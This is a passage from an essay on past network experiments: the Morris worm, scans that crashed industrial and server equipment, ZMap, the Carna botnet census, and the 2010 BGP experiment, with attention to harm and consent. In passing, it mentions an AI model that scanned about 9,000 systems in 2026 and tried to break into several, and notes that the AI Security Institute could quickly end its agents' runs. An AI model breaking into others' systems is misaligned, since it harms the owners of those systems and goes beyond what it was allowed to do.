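This gave administrators an easy defence, because they could program a clean computer to answer yes. So Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes, according to the Second Circuit. He expected shutdowns to limit the extra copies, since shutting down a computer killed the worm on it and computers were typically shut down once every week or two.

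The programmers who reconstructed the code describe the rule a little differently. In *A Tour of the Worm*, a detailed University of Utah study of the worm's internals, Seeley (1989) explains that a new copy started running first and then contacted any copy already there. The two compared random numbers to settle which would shut down. One new copy in seven skipped this step, so the comparison could not eliminate it. On either description, seven contacts with occupied computers should add one copy overall.

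The following simplified model is the author's own and comes from none of these studies. Suppose that every vulnerable computer already has a copy and that each copy makes q successful contacts an hour. One contact in seven adds a copy, so the number of copies, N, grows at a rate of q/7 an hour. If computers restart once a week, or every 168 hours, they remove copies at a rate of 1/168 an hour. The net change is:

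dN/dt = (q/7 − 1/168) × N

The number of copies grows when q/7 is greater than 1/168, that is, when q is greater than 1/24. The total stays stable only if each copy makes no more than one successful contact a day.

| Successful contacts per copy | Number of copies in the model |
|---|---|
| One every two days | Halves in about 10 days |
| One a day | Stays level |
| Two a day | Doubles in about 5 days |
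| One an hour | Doubles in about 5 hours |
| Twelve an hour | Doubles in about 24 minutes |

The worm's schedule could exceed this limit. A copy cleared its list of infected computers every 12 hours, and Spafford notes that it might then reinfect them. Even a copy that knew of only one other vulnerable computer could therefore contact it twice a day. If computers restarted every two weeks instead of every week, the limit would fall to one contact every two days.

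Load measurements at Utah suggest that the real rate was far higher. Seeley tracked the load on the computer science department's main machine, measured as the average number of jobs waiting to run. On a normal evening it was between 0.5 and 2. The worm arrived at 8.49 pm Pacific time. The load reached 5 by 9.21 and 16 by 10.01, so it was doubling about every 24 minutes. In the model, doubling that fast requires about 12 contacts an hour from each copy, nearly 300 times the stable rate. To keep the number of copies level at that rate, Morris would have had to make the worm ignore about one "yes" in 2,000 instead of one in seven.

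The comparison is rough, because the load included other work and the worm was still reaching new computers. The model also ignores that an overloaded machine slows down the copies on it. On the other hand, it assumes that a restarted computer stays clean for a while, which was not true at Utah. The machine there hit its limit of 100 processes at 10.06 and became unusable. An administrator killed the worms at 10.20, but within about 20 minutes reinfection had driven the load to 27. He shut the machine down at 10.49 and restarted it, but by 11.21 the load was 37 even though he kept killing worms.

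Eichin and Rochlis also found timing errors in the worm's check for existing copies, so the one-in-seven rule was probably not the only cause of the extra copies. If several copies reached a clean computer at once, each could find no existing copy, and all but one would then become immune to later checks. On a slow computer, the exchange between two copies could time out, and both would keep running. The extra copies slowed the computer further, which let more copies survive.

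Copies that lost the comparison also kept running until they had worked through a long series of password guesses, and they could infect other machines in the meantime. New copies did not inherit their parent's list of infected computers, so they often attacked the machine they had just come from. Spafford still considered the one-in-seven rule the likely main cause of the overload. The model suggests that the rule would have caused it even if the rest of the code had worked perfectly.

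### The warning and the clean-up

Morris soon noticed that the worm was spreading much faster than he expected, and contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3.34 am Eastern time on 3 November, Sudduth anonymously posted a warning to an internet mailing list with three steps for stopping the spread. The Second Circuit says the message got through too late because the network was clogged.

The fight against the worm also delayed the message. Seeley reports that a mail relay held it for almost two days because the relay's operators had shut it down to combat the worm. Eichin and Rochlis give the delay there as 20 hours, but the message's routing record, which they reproduce, supports Seeley's figure. The relay received the message at 3.47 on Thursday morning, and the next machine did not get it until late on Friday night, Pacific time. It reached MIT just before six on Saturday morning,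 more than 50 hours after Sudduth posted it.

Sudduth's warning arrived too late to be of much use, since administrators had removed the worm from most sites by Friday evening. Had it arrived on time, it might have helped a great deal, because it explained how to block a break-in route through a program that gives out information about a computer's users. Other people did not circulate a description of that route until Thursday evening, nearly 16 hours after Sudduth sent his message. But the warning could not have stopped the worm by itself. Administrators across the country would have had to read it and act on it, and some had computers too overloaded to display their mail. At Purdue, Spafford at first mistook the overload for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

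Volunteers at universities did most of the work of stopping the worm. Programmers at Berkeley sent out a first repair before 6 am on Thursday, and teams there and at MIT had reconstructed the worm's code by Friday morning. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, but that cut them off from repairs and delayed mail to other sites that depended on them. Eichin and Rochlis argue that sites which disconnected at the first sign of trouble hurt themselves and everyone else. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and could exchange their findings.

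The MIT team also ran the worm deliberately to see what it did. They considered cutting the test machines off completely, but their workstations depended on file servers and other network services, and building a self-sufficient system would have taken time. Instead, they put a filtering device between the test machines and the rest of the network. They say they would have built the isolated system if they had judged the risk to other computers too great. Even while cleaning up an accident, the team accepted weaker isolation because it was more convenient.

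Repairs stopped most of the copies, but Spafford writes that network monitors were still recording infection attempts in early December, a month after the release. Later that year, after a separate break-in, the US defence research agency DARPA set up a Computer Emergency Response Team to coordinate responses to future emergencies on the Arpanet and its military counterpart.

### How much harm the worm did

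The worm destroyed no files and revealed no passwords, but people lost time and the use of their computers. The affected sites included universities, military sites and medical research facilities. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per installation. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its loss at $72,500 and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000. Both attributed the loss mainly to staff time.

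Nobody has a reliable total for what the Morris worm cost. A Harvard researcher cited by GAO estimated between $100,000 and $10 million, but the two laboratories' figures add up to $172,500, so if they are right, the low end of that range is too low. *Viruses*, a trade article by Zalud (1989), put the cost at $96 million. The Cornell commission dismissed an estimate of about that size as grossly exaggerated and self-serving, according to *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible*, a summary posted online by Geymont (1989).

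The number of infected computers is just as uncertain. The usual figure is 6,000, and Eichin and Rochlis were present when it originated. On the Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected about 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10% figure "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet and got 6,000, which some then presented as a minimum.

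There was little reason to expect the same infection rate everywhere, because the worm could infect only two types of computer running Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system, and these weren't equally common at every site. The Harvard researcher asked internet users about infections and arrived at a range of 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford's estimate of less than 5% also implies fewer than 3,000. These estimates are probably closer to the truth than 6,000, but neither is a full count. GAO found that nobody had made an official one, partly because no organisation was responsible for the internet as a whole.

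### Limits, stopping and consent compared

Both worms relied on their own copies to keep the numbers down, but the copies had too little information to do it. The corrupted Xerox worm had no count of the machines it had crashed. Morris's copies could check for others on the same computer but couldn't detect that the total was rising across the network. The worm watcher was a better limit because it measured growth from outside and didn't depend on the worm working properly. Morris would have found it much harder to build one because he couldn't see the whole internet, which was a good reason to try the worm on a small closed network first.

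The Xerox worm couldn't damage files on a disk because it lacked the software needed to write to one. Morris's worm wrote files to the computers it entered, then deleted them to hide its activity. Other people's data was safe only because Morris hadn't programmed the worm to harm it. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files.

The two worms differed most clearly in how they could be stopped. Shoch and Hupp gave every segment a stop command that overrode everything else, whereas Morris added the one-in-seven rule to keep his worm alive if other people tried to block it. He could have included a secret stop command, but it would have had to travel over the same congested and partly disconnected network as Sudduth's warning. An expiry date in every copy would have needed no message. Each segment of the simplest Xerox worm did something similar by shutting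 down after a random interval, but this was to test how the worm replaced lost segments.

The AI Security Institute could end its agents' runs quickly because it had access to the systems they ran on. Morris had no access to most of the computers running his worm, so their administrators had to stop it.

Consent at Xerox was informal. Shoch and Hupp write that running a worm depended on the cooperation of the machines' users, and they reassured them that the programs could not touch their disks. They don't describe asking each person for permission, and an automatic reply from a machine's memory test didn't show that its user had agreed. But the users worked in the same research centre and could take back a machine by restarting it. Morris had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, but his worm spread to computers where he had none, in some cases by guessing other people's passwords.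 He had also designed it to be hard to detect and remove, so the owners had no chance to refuse it beforehand and could do little to withdraw their machines once it arrived.

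## Network scans that stopped equipment, and rules for scanning strangers' machines

The Xerox and Morris worms ran their own code on the computers they reached. A network scan only sends messages to computers and records the replies, but scans have still set a robotic arm moving, ruined microchips and locked up hundreds of server components. Researchers also scan the whole internet, which means contacting billions of addresses without the owners' permission.

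### What a scan sends

A ping sweep shows which machines are on a network by sending a short message, a ping, to every address in a range and noting which ones reply. A port scan shows what those machines are running. Programs that accept connections listen on numbered ports (web servers usually use port 80), and the scanner tries many ports to see which are open. A vulnerability scan looks for known weaknesses in the programs behind the open ports, often by working out their version numbers or sending messages that a flawed program would mishandle.

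*Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems* (Helms, Salazar and colleagues, 2017), a study led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explains how a gentle port scan works. Two computers normally open a connection in three steps: one sends a request, the other acknowledges it, and the first confirms. The scanner sends the request, detects from the acknowledgement that the port is open, and never confirms. The other computer keeps a record of the unfinished connection until a time limit expires. One such request uses almost none of its resources, but a flood of them can leave it unable to respond.

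Scans that try to identify a program are riskier. If the scanner can't identify the program listening on a port, it tries messages in the formats that various programs use. A program may crash when it receives a message its programmers never expected.

Old industrial controllers, the small computers that operate equipment such as valves, pumps or robotic arms, are especially prone to failing when scanned. In *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, a short guide from Sandia National Laboratories, Duggan (2005) explains that these computers stay in service much longer than office computers. Their processors are typically generations out of date and easy to overload, and the traffic from a scan can overwhelm their slow networks. A controller also does one job and may receive the same few kinds of message for years, so careless programming in its network software can go unnoticed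 until a scan sends a different kind.

### Sandia's three accidents

Duggan's guide opens with three accidents. In one, someone ran a ping sweep on a live network that controlled nine-foot (2.7-metre) robotic arms. One arm, whose controller was on standby, became active and swung around 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of its reach.

In another case, a ping sweep meant to list the machines on a factory's network froze a system that controlled microchip production. This destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs used to make chips.

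The third accident happened during a penetration test. A gas utility had hired a security consultancy to test its office network, and the testers carelessly strayed into a part connected directly to the pipeline control system. Their test locked up the control system, and the utility could not send gas to its customers for four hours.

The gas outage was the only one of these accidents that clearly harmed outsiders, and the only one in which the testers went outside their scope. Isolating the control system from the office network would have prevented it. The people who ran the two ping sweeps apparently scanned the networks they meant to scan, but they didn't foresee what a routine message would do to the equipment.

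Duggan gives no company names or dates. Helms and colleagues looked for more information and found it only in RISI, a database of industrial security incidents, which dates two of the accidents to 1998 and one to 2004. They also found that most papers reporting trouble from scans of industrial networks cite Duggan's guide, so a long list of such papers may rest largely on the same three accidents.

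Duggan recommends getting the information in ways that send no traffic to working equipment:

| What the tester wants to know | Usual method | Safer substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines are on the network | Ping sweep | Read the tables stored in switches and routers, trace the cables, or listen to existing traffic |
| Which services they run | Port scan | List the open ports from the machine itself, or scan a duplicate |
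| Which weaknesses those services have | Vulnerability scan | Find the software version on the machine and look it up in a public list of flaws, or scan a duplicate |

These substitutes can take more work, and some miss things. A tester who only listens to traffic won't detect an idle machine, as Helms and colleagues point out, and an intruder could have plugged that machine in. Like CPNI, Duggan wants the operators on call whenever testers assess a live system. If the equipment can run under manual control, someone who knows how to run it that way should be present.

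### How often scans make devices fail

Helms and colleagues tested whether scanning deserved its bad reputation. Livermore and two other national laboratories scanned 38 devices, most of them for electricity or gas systems, in three test networks. They used light scans that their industry partners considered safe on working systems, as well as aggressive ones that tried thousands of ports. They checked during and after the scans whether the devices still worked properly.

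The device that failed was a protective relay, which disconnects part of a power network when it detects a fault. It stopped communicating over its network port during a series of increasingly aggressive scans, and the testers had to switch it off and on again. The light scans caused no failures. Helms and colleagues concluded that scanning is unlikely to harm the safety and resilience of energy systems.

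One failure in 38 is a rate of 2.6%. The study does not calculate its uncertainty, but the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 14%. The interval is wide because there were few devices and only one failure. The interval assumes that the 38 devices were a random sample of the equipment in use, which they were not.

Even a low failure rate matters at a large site. If each device has the same chance p of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of n devices fails is:

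1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate per device | Chance of at least one failure among 10 devices | Among 100 devices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2.6% | 23% | 93% |
| 14% | 78% | Almost 100% |

At the rate in the study, then, an operator who scanned 100 devices aggressively should expect to restart two or three of them.

The failures would probably not be independent, because companies often buy many devices of the same model. Suppose a site has 100 identical devices that all react the same way. The chance of any failure is then only 2.6%, but if one device fails, they all do. The average number of failures is the same as if the devices failed independently, but losing 100 at once is much worse than losing two or three.

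A device may also react differently to the same scan on different occasions. When Helms and colleagues retested the relay, it froze during one series of 50 scans but survived 71 scans in a repeat of the test. They eventually found a pair of scans that froze it reliably, but they never established the cause. The relay was the only modern device in its test network with a particular operating system, but two older devices ran the same system without trouble. An operator therefore can't assume that a device is safe to scan just because it survived one scan.

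The study is weak evidence about the kind of equipment in Duggan's accidents. Only three of the devices were old designs. The testers mainly checked that these kept replying to pings, that their front panels worked and that their event logs were clear, but not whether they still measured accurately. None of the three failed these checks, but with so few devices, the 95% interval for their failure rate extends from zero to about 71%. The gas devices had the same limited checks, which could have missed a device that replied normally but miscalculated gas flow.

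Helms and colleagues rated the relay's failure as medium impact. This seems lenient, because they defined high impact to include any case where a service on the device stops responding. They also could not say what the failure would have done to a real power network. Livermore had a grid simulation that could have helped, but planned to use it only if a device in its own test network failed, and none did.

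The results do support the narrower conclusion that most modern devices survive most scans. Both industry partners that Helms and colleagues interviewed scan their systems routinely and had seen only limited problems. But this doesn't show that an operator can safely run an unfamiliar scan across a whole working site, especially one with old equipment.

Helms and colleagues also report an argument from their discussions with industry that if a device fails when scanned, the device is at fault. An attacker would probably scan it too, so its owner is better off finding the weakness first. This is a good argument for scanning a spare device in a laboratory, which is where Duggan wants testers to look for such flaws, but a poor one for scanning equipment that is controlling a pipeline.

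### The Heartbleed scans of 2014

In April 2014, administrators scanned their networks for Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Some of the scans disabled large numbers of Integrated Lights-Out (iLO) cards at once. Administrators use these cards to manage HP servers remotely, and older versions stopped responding when scanned.

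HP (2014) confirmed the problem in a security bulletin. The second-generation card, iLO 2, did not have the Heartbleed flaw and failed only when a scanner tested it for Heartbleed. HP rated the fault's severity 7.8 out of 10 and released new firmware to fix it. In another notice, quoted by Saso, an executive at the technology reseller Dasher, HP said that first-generation cards also locked up and that the servers' operating systems kept running normally.

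The scans therefore cut off remote management but left the servers running. However, VandenBrink (2014) writes in *Be Careful what you Scan for!* that administrators had to shut down the whole server and unplug both of its power cables to revive the card.

Administrators' reports suggest that the cards often failed in large batches. *HeartBleed makes my fingers bleed* (2014), a post on HP's user forum, describes 330 failures among one type of server alone, with others still to check. A user in another thread, *iLo2 lost connection to blades* (2014), counted around 100 affected servers and noticed that only cards with very old firmware had stayed connected. The blogger patpro crashed six cards with a scan and could reproduce the failure every time. Nobody appears to have verified these figures, but they fit HP's account and show how failures can cluster at a site with many devices of the same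 model.

HP treated the failure as a fault in its card, which supports the argument that the device is to blame. But the administrators could have avoided most of the trouble. The crash was so easy to reproduce that scanning a single card of each model first would probably have revealed it and required only one restart. The harm to outsiders was slight, because the administrators were scanning their own equipment and the servers kept working until someone had to unplug them.

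### Scanning the whole internet

People who scan the internet can't first test the scan on every model of equipment it might reach. Researchers run these scans anyway because the results can show, for example, how many servers still have a dangerous flaw.

*ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) introduced a free scanner that made internet-wide scanning much easier. From a single ordinary server, the scanner could try one port at every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes. IPv4 is the older of the internet's two addressing systems and has about 4.3 billion possible addresses.

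At that speed, the order of the addresses matters. ZMap can send about 1.4 million requests a second. If it took the addresses in numerical order, a network with 65,536 of them would receive all its requests within about a twentieth of a second. ZMap avoids such bursts by visiting the addresses in a scrambled order. It treats each address as a number and calculates the next one with this formula:

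next address = (current address × g) mod p

Here p is a prime number slightly larger than the number of addresses, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. For a suitable choice of g, called a primitive root, the sequence visits every number from 1 to p − 1 exactly once before repeating. With p = 7 and g = 3, the order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. ZMap doesn't need to store a list of the addresses it has already tried, and it can pick a new g to get a different order for each scan. The network with 65,536 addresses now gets one request about every 0.04 seconds for 44 minutes, or roughly 1,000 bytes a second, which is negligible for a network of that size.

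The researchers also made it easy to find out who was scanning. Each scanning machine's name identified it as a research scanner, and its web page explained the project and gave an email address for opting out. They warned their university's IT staff, who were likely to receive complaints. They advised other researchers to scan no more than their work required, and considered it obvious that nobody should enter protected systems or exploit weaknesses found by scanning.

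For their largest survey, the researchers slowed each scan to 12 hours and sent it from 64 of their own addresses so that it would trigger fewer false alarms. They acknowledged that this could conflict with their wish not to hide from administrators who would want to know about the scans.

Durumeric and colleagues ran about 200 internet-wide scans in a year, and 145 recipients of the scans emailed them. Most of these emails warned that the researchers' machines might be infected or politely asked them to stop. The researchers excluded the networks of 91 organisations and individuals from later scans, a total of 3,753,899 addresses, or 0.11% of all public addresses. Two internet providers accounted for about half of the excluded addresses.

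Fifteen recipients threatened legal action or retaliation, and in two cases someone flooded the university's network with traffic. According to the abstract of a ZMap talk, archived by InfoconDB, somebody once mistook the scans for an Iranian attack on American banks, and the FBI visited the researchers.

These numbers are tiny for a project that contacted billions of addresses, but they are poor evidence that everyone else consented. Many owners probably never noticed the scans, and others may not have bothered to complain. An opt-out also comes too late for a machine that crashes on the first message. Durumeric and colleagues, who did not claim to have consent, wrote that asking every owner in advance would be impossible and that the most they could do was minimise harm and let people withdraw.

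Careful researchers can still crash a stranger's software. In *No Need for Black Chambers*, Mayer, Zauner and colleagues (2015) studied the encryption of email servers across the internet. Their scan needed at least 551 connections for every port they tested on a server. They worried about overloading the servers, so they spread the connections over several minutes and tried the scan on devices with very little computing power. They also identified themselves and offered an opt-out, much as the ZMap researchers had.

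Mayer and colleagues received 89 emails, of which 52 were automatic alerts and 16 were requests for exclusion. While investigating one complaint, they found a bug that crashed part of Dovecot, a mail server program. Dovecot's developers fixed it soon after hearing about it. The researchers had taken precautions against overload, but overload did not cause this crash. Their published contact address helped more because it gave the person affected somewhere to report the problem.

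Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues still consider the 2013 practices sound in *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024), but warn that following them doesn't prove a study is ethical. They now also advise researchers to run new scanning code on their own systems and start with small experiments, much as Duggan advises for industrial networks. Before scanning, researchers should check whether someone else has already collected the data.

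The ZMap team now lets requests for exclusion from its scans expire after one or two years, because addresses change hands. Most of the owners who asked to be excluded don't ask again. They may no longer mind being scanned, but some may not realise that their request has expired.

Opting out also protects people less as more organisations scan. In early 2024, ZMap accounted for about a third of all internet-wide scan traffic. Most of the ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, and none of the 100 networks that sent the most belonged to a university. Owners who want to avoid all scans have to contact each scanner separately or block the scans themselves. In 2013, Durumeric and colleagues suggested a standard signal that a machine could send to decline scans. Honest scanners could respect it, but criminals also use ZMap and would have little reason to.

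### The Internet Census of 2012

The number of machines in a scan is a poor measure of how intrusive it is. ZMap contacts billions of addresses without logging in to any of them, while the AI model that scanned about 9,000 systems in 2026 tried to break into several. The anonymous Internet Census of 2012 broke into a huge number of other people's devices and used them to scan the internet.

*Internet Census 2012* is its creators' own account of a project that grew out of a joke about trying a default password on random addresses. Many household routers and television set-top boxes accepted a default password or required none. The creators installed a small scanning program on about 420,000 devices and ran their census from March to December 2012. They called these devices the Carna botnet. A botnet is a group of devices that someone controls without the owners' permission.

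They expected the botnet to grow by doubling, as a worm does. One device trying ten addresses a second should find another open device within an hour, and the two together should find two more in the next hour. After 16 or 17 doublings, the botnet would have about 100,000 devices. Unlike Morris, they kept control of the growth, halting automatic installation at about 30,000 devices in their first trial.

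They also set limits under the heading "Be Nice". The program ran at the lowest priority, made no permanent changes and included a watchdog to stop it if something went wrong. It came with a text file that described the project and gave an email address. They say they ignored the traffic passing through the devices. After finding industrial control systems and door security systems among the rarer device types, they decided not to install the program on any of the rare ones.

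These limits gave the owners little control. At Xerox, people could take back a machine by restarting it. Restarting a router also removed the census program, but the authors searched for open devices every 24 hours and installed it again. Few owners would have seen the text file, since it was stored on a device most people never log in to.

The researchers also disabled remote login on the devices to keep out Aidra, malware that was spreading in the same way. This may well have protected some owners from something worse, but it changed how their devices worked without their knowledge.

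Keeping the program off industrial equipment also did not protect that equipment from the scans. The scans sent messages to more than 700 ports at every IPv4 address to identify the programs there. Helms and colleagues later classed this type of scan as invasive because it can crash old software. Any industrial controller with a public address would have been a target, and a controller that had crashed would have been hard to distinguish from one that was ignoring the messages.

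Durumeric and colleagues call the census illegal and note that ZMap could scan at a similar speed without stolen resources. ZMap was not yet public in 2012, but the census authors could have lawfully rented machines instead. Another research team had already used 25 rented Amazon machines to scan one port across the internet in about a day for around $300. At that price, scanning 700 ports once would have cost about $210,000. The census authors avoided most of this expense by using equipment and internet connections that other people had paid for.

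SecurityWeek reported a claim that the botnet had shut down after the census was complete. Device owners could not easily check this, and because the authors were anonymous, it was hard to hold anyone to account. People who objected to the ZMap scans could at least complain to a university.

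## The routing experiment that disrupted part of the internet in 2010

On 27 August 2010, an experiment by Duke University and RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, disrupted routes in more than 60 countries by sending out a valid but unusual routing announcement. Unlike a scanner, which has to contact every machine directly, the experiment only had to send the announcement to a few neighbouring networks, whose routers passed it on to the rest of the internet. A second research group caused a similar fault in January 2019, although it had tested its announcement on several kinds of router and warned operators in advance.

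### How routers pass on what they don't recognise

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, such as those of internet providers, universities and large companies. Their routers, the machines that direct traffic, use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses each network can reach. *DISCO*, a paper by Hlavacek, Cunha and colleagues, gives the example of network 10 announcing the address block 1.2.0.0/16 to network 2. Network 2 can then announce to its own neighbours that it can reach the block through network 10, and the route can spread across the internet in the same way.

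Two neighbouring routers exchange announcements over a long-lasting connection called a session. If the session ends, each router normally discards the routes it learned from the other and tells its other neighbours. One broken session can therefore affect thousands of address blocks.

Each announcement includes attributes, which are labelled pieces of information about the route. If the sender marks an attribute as optional and transitive, a router that doesn't recognise it should pass it on unchanged. This lets some networks adopt a new feature before the others have upgraded, and BGP might hardly have developed without it. But the blogger benjojo writes that it looks like a very bad idea, because routers spread information whose effects they can't assess.

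### The experiment and the checks beforehand

The Duke group was designing a more secure version of BGP. Routers mostly accept announcements without verifying them, so a network can announce addresses that belong to someone else. In the group's design, optional transitive attributes would carry certification information. Upgraded routers would check it, and older ones would pass it on without checking it.

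This information takes up a lot of space, so the group wanted to know whether real routers would pass on such a long attribute. The group had no addresses or network number of its own and asked RIPE NCC to make the announcement. RIPE NCC's Routing Information Service (RIS) records BGP updates from about 600 routers and had supported routing research for years.

Romijn's *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment* describes two checks. The Duke group supplied a modified version of Quagga, the free routing program that RIS used, and RIPE NCC examined the modification for security and protocol problems. RIPE NCC also sent the announcement through a second copy of Quagga to catch any breach of the BGP standard before the announcement reached the internet. The announcement was valid, but neither check could show how other makes of router would handle it.

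According to Romijn's slides, *Incident analysis with RIPE NCC tools*, RIPE NCC expected one of three results: the attribute would arrive intact, a network along the way would remove it, or some networks would drop the route, so it would take a different path. RIPE NCC had seen the first two results in an earlier test of another BGP feature. None of the three involved a router damaging the attribute.

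At 08:41 UTC on a Friday, RIPE NCC announced a block of 256 addresses to all its neighbours at several Dutch internet exchanges, where networks connect to one another. The announcement carried 3,000 bytes of zeros in an attribute type that nobody had ever announced on the internet. RIPE NCC withdrew it 27 minutes later.

### How a valid message broke other connections

The announcement reached routers running IOS XR, a Cisco operating system for large routers. According to a Cisco security advisory (2010), these routers corrupted the unfamiliar attribute and then sent the announcement on. The next router, which could be of any make and work perfectly, received an invalid message and ended the session, as the BGP standard required.

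RIPE NCC's first notice about the incident, which Mangin (2010), in *Did your BGP crash today?*, quotes in full, gives more detail. In samples from affected operators, the attribute's length field said 233 bytes, but 237 bytes of data followed. RIPE NCC suspected that the faulty routers had misread the original length. One byte can store numbers only up to 255, so BGP uses two bytes for the length of a longer attribute:

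3,000 = (11 × 256) + 184

The two bytes here are 11 and 184. A router that ignored the first would treat the attribute as 184 bytes long. RIPE NCC calculated that the whole message would then shrink to 236 bytes, close to the size operators had seen. Cisco's advisory confirms the corruption but doesn't explain how it happened.

Routers that lose a session usually reconnect and exchange their routes again. While the experimental route was active, a faulty router could therefore resend the corrupted message and lose the new session too. Cisco (2009) had described a similar cycle, in which a different IOS XR fault made sessions fail repeatedly until the sender of an invalid attribute stopped sending it. Each time a session failed, the routers also lost their other routes through it, so an experiment with one block of 256 addresses disrupted thousands of unrelated blocks.

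In its first notice, RIPE NCC said it had stopped the announcement as soon as it discovered the problem. It later told its members that the experiment had ended on schedule and that it had discovered the harm shortly afterwards. Romijn's article gives the same sequence. If the later account is right, the short time limit set by the experimenters ended the disruption before they noticed it.

### What RIPE NCC measured, and what it left out

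RIPE NCC compared its records from that morning with normal conditions. At the time, networks were announcing about 320,000 address blocks.

| Measure | Normal conditions | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Routing updates | Usual rate | Up to 20 times the usual rate |
| Unstable address blocks | Less than 0.1% | Peak of 1.4%, or almost 4,500 |
| Blocks that disappeared for a time between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC | 0.11% to 0.26% on three other days | 0.69% |

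Romijn counted a block as unstable if RIS recorded more than 100 updates about it in five minutes. The share of unstable blocks quickly fell from its peak to about 0.8% and stayed there until the experiment ended. Most blocks were back to normal about 20 minutes later. By Romijn's own figures, the peak was at least 14 times the usual level, though he describes it as about nine times.

He concluded from the disappearances that the experiment had made an additional 0.5% of blocks, about 1,600, completely unreachable. These blocks also stayed unreachable for longer than usual.

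The effects varied by location. The RIS collector in Vienna recorded many more updates per neighbour than any other. Earl Zmijewski of Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, reported in CircleID's *House of Cards* (2010) that Renesys had separately found more than 3,500 unstable blocks, including 832 in the United States, 336 in Russia and 277 in Argentina. Renesys's total may be lower because it monitored different routers or defined instability differently.

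The servers that translate domain names into addresses mostly kept working. The experiment did not affect the root servers at the top of that system. Two servers for France's .fr domain became almost unreachable, but the other five were unaffected, so users would have noticed a delay at most.

RIPE NCC said the experiment disrupted a "small, but significant percentage of global Internet traffic", but these figures count address blocks, not traffic. One block may be almost unused while another serves a large provider's customers. In the comments under Romijn's article, a reply apparently from RIPE NCC says that traffic at the Amsterdam exchange fell by about 100 gigabits a second, mostly because of one very large operator. RIPE NCC left this out because it couldn't tell whether the traffic had stopped or taken another route. Another commenter reported falls of 10–20% at the London and Amsterdam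 exchanges and a major effect on BT's customers in Britain, but gave no evidence.

The figures also omit the time engineers lost. Operators on at least three mailing lists tried to work out what had happened. In *Research experiment disrupts Internet, for some*, Soares (2010) wrote that a customer had to restart a large Cisco router that had run out of memory. The router ran a different Cisco operating system, and Soares wasn't sure that the experiment was the cause.

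### The argument over blame

Most commenters on Romijn's article blamed Cisco. They argued that RIPE NCC had followed the standard and that Cisco could have found the bug by feeding its routers random messages, a long-established way to test software. Mauch (2010), on a mailing list for Cisco users, also blamed the bug and added that operators who don't update their routers should expect trouble. But updating would not have helped that morning because, according to Cisco's advisory, the bug affected every IOS XR router that used BGP, and Cisco released the fix only after the experiment.

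In *BGP et le désormais célèbre attribut 99*, the French network engineer Bortzmeyer (2010) defended testing on the live internet. He argued that any of the 40,000 to 50,000 active networks could have sent the same announcement, so it was better for RIPE NCC to reveal the bug than for an attacker to exploit it. No laboratory has every combination of router and software, and the bug was easy to miss because the faulty router caused trouble only for the next router. He warned that if people condemn researchers for revealing such problems, nobody will dare to test, and everyone will learn of the problems from a real attack.

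Zmijewski thought the experimenters should have known better. In February 2009, a small Czech provider had accidentally sent a valid but extremely long announcement, and routers around the world had failed to handle it. He thought that incident made it foolhardy to assume every router would follow the standard, and he called the result of the 2010 experiment "completely predictable". Nextgov's *Researchers knock part of the Internet offline* (2010) quotes him as saying that the days of academics playing with a live network were more or less over.

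Nobody outside Cisco could have predicted this particular bug, but Zmijewski was right that the experimenters should have considered the possibility of a failure of this kind. Bortzmeyer's point about laboratories is true in general but weaker here, because the bug affected every IOS XR router that used BGP. The experimenters would probably have found it by testing one such router with an ordinary router connected behind it. RIPE NCC may not have owned such expensive equipment, but it could have asked an operator or Cisco to run the test.

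Cisco's responsibility for the bug doesn't settle whether the experiment was acceptable. The operators who lost routes had not agreed to help look for bugs, and many of them had no faulty routers. Several commenters who defended RIPE NCC still thought it should have warned operators beforehand.

The BGP standard also made the damage worse because it required a router to end the whole session over one bad message. Under a later standard, RFC 7606 (2015), routers treat only the affected routes as unreachable and keep the session open where possible. If every router had done this in 2010, the main loss would have been the experimental block, which nobody needed.

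### RIPE NCC's new requirements

Romijn wrote that future experiments with RIPE NCC would need a comprehensive impact assessment, enough notice for operators to prepare, and responsible handling of any vulnerability they revealed. In September, RIPE NCC's *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010) confirmed that the organisation had changed its internal procedures to give operators advance notice. Neither text gives a minimum notice period or says whether the assessment must include a laboratory test.

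The requirement about vulnerabilities addressed a mistake RIPE NCC made after the experiment. RIPE NCC sent its first notice to a closed mailing list, but someone forwarded the notice to a public one the same day. It gave the attribute's type, length and contents, so an attacker could have repeated the disruption before operators installed Cisco's fix. Zmijewski deliberately left those details out of his article. RIPE NCC later declined to publish the modified version of Quagga for the same reason.

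Bortzmeyer's only criticism of RIPE NCC was that it gave no notice. But he doubted that warnings would have helped much, because overworked operations staff usually ignore them.

### The announced experiment of 2018–2019

In December 2018, Herzberg, Katz-Bassett and colleagues (2018) announced a similar experiment on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group. They wanted to help networks check whether the sender of a routing announcement is entitled to make it. A system for this already existed, but networks had been slow to adopt it. In the paper that came out of the project, Hlavacek and colleagues blame the delay on a manual and error-prone certification process.

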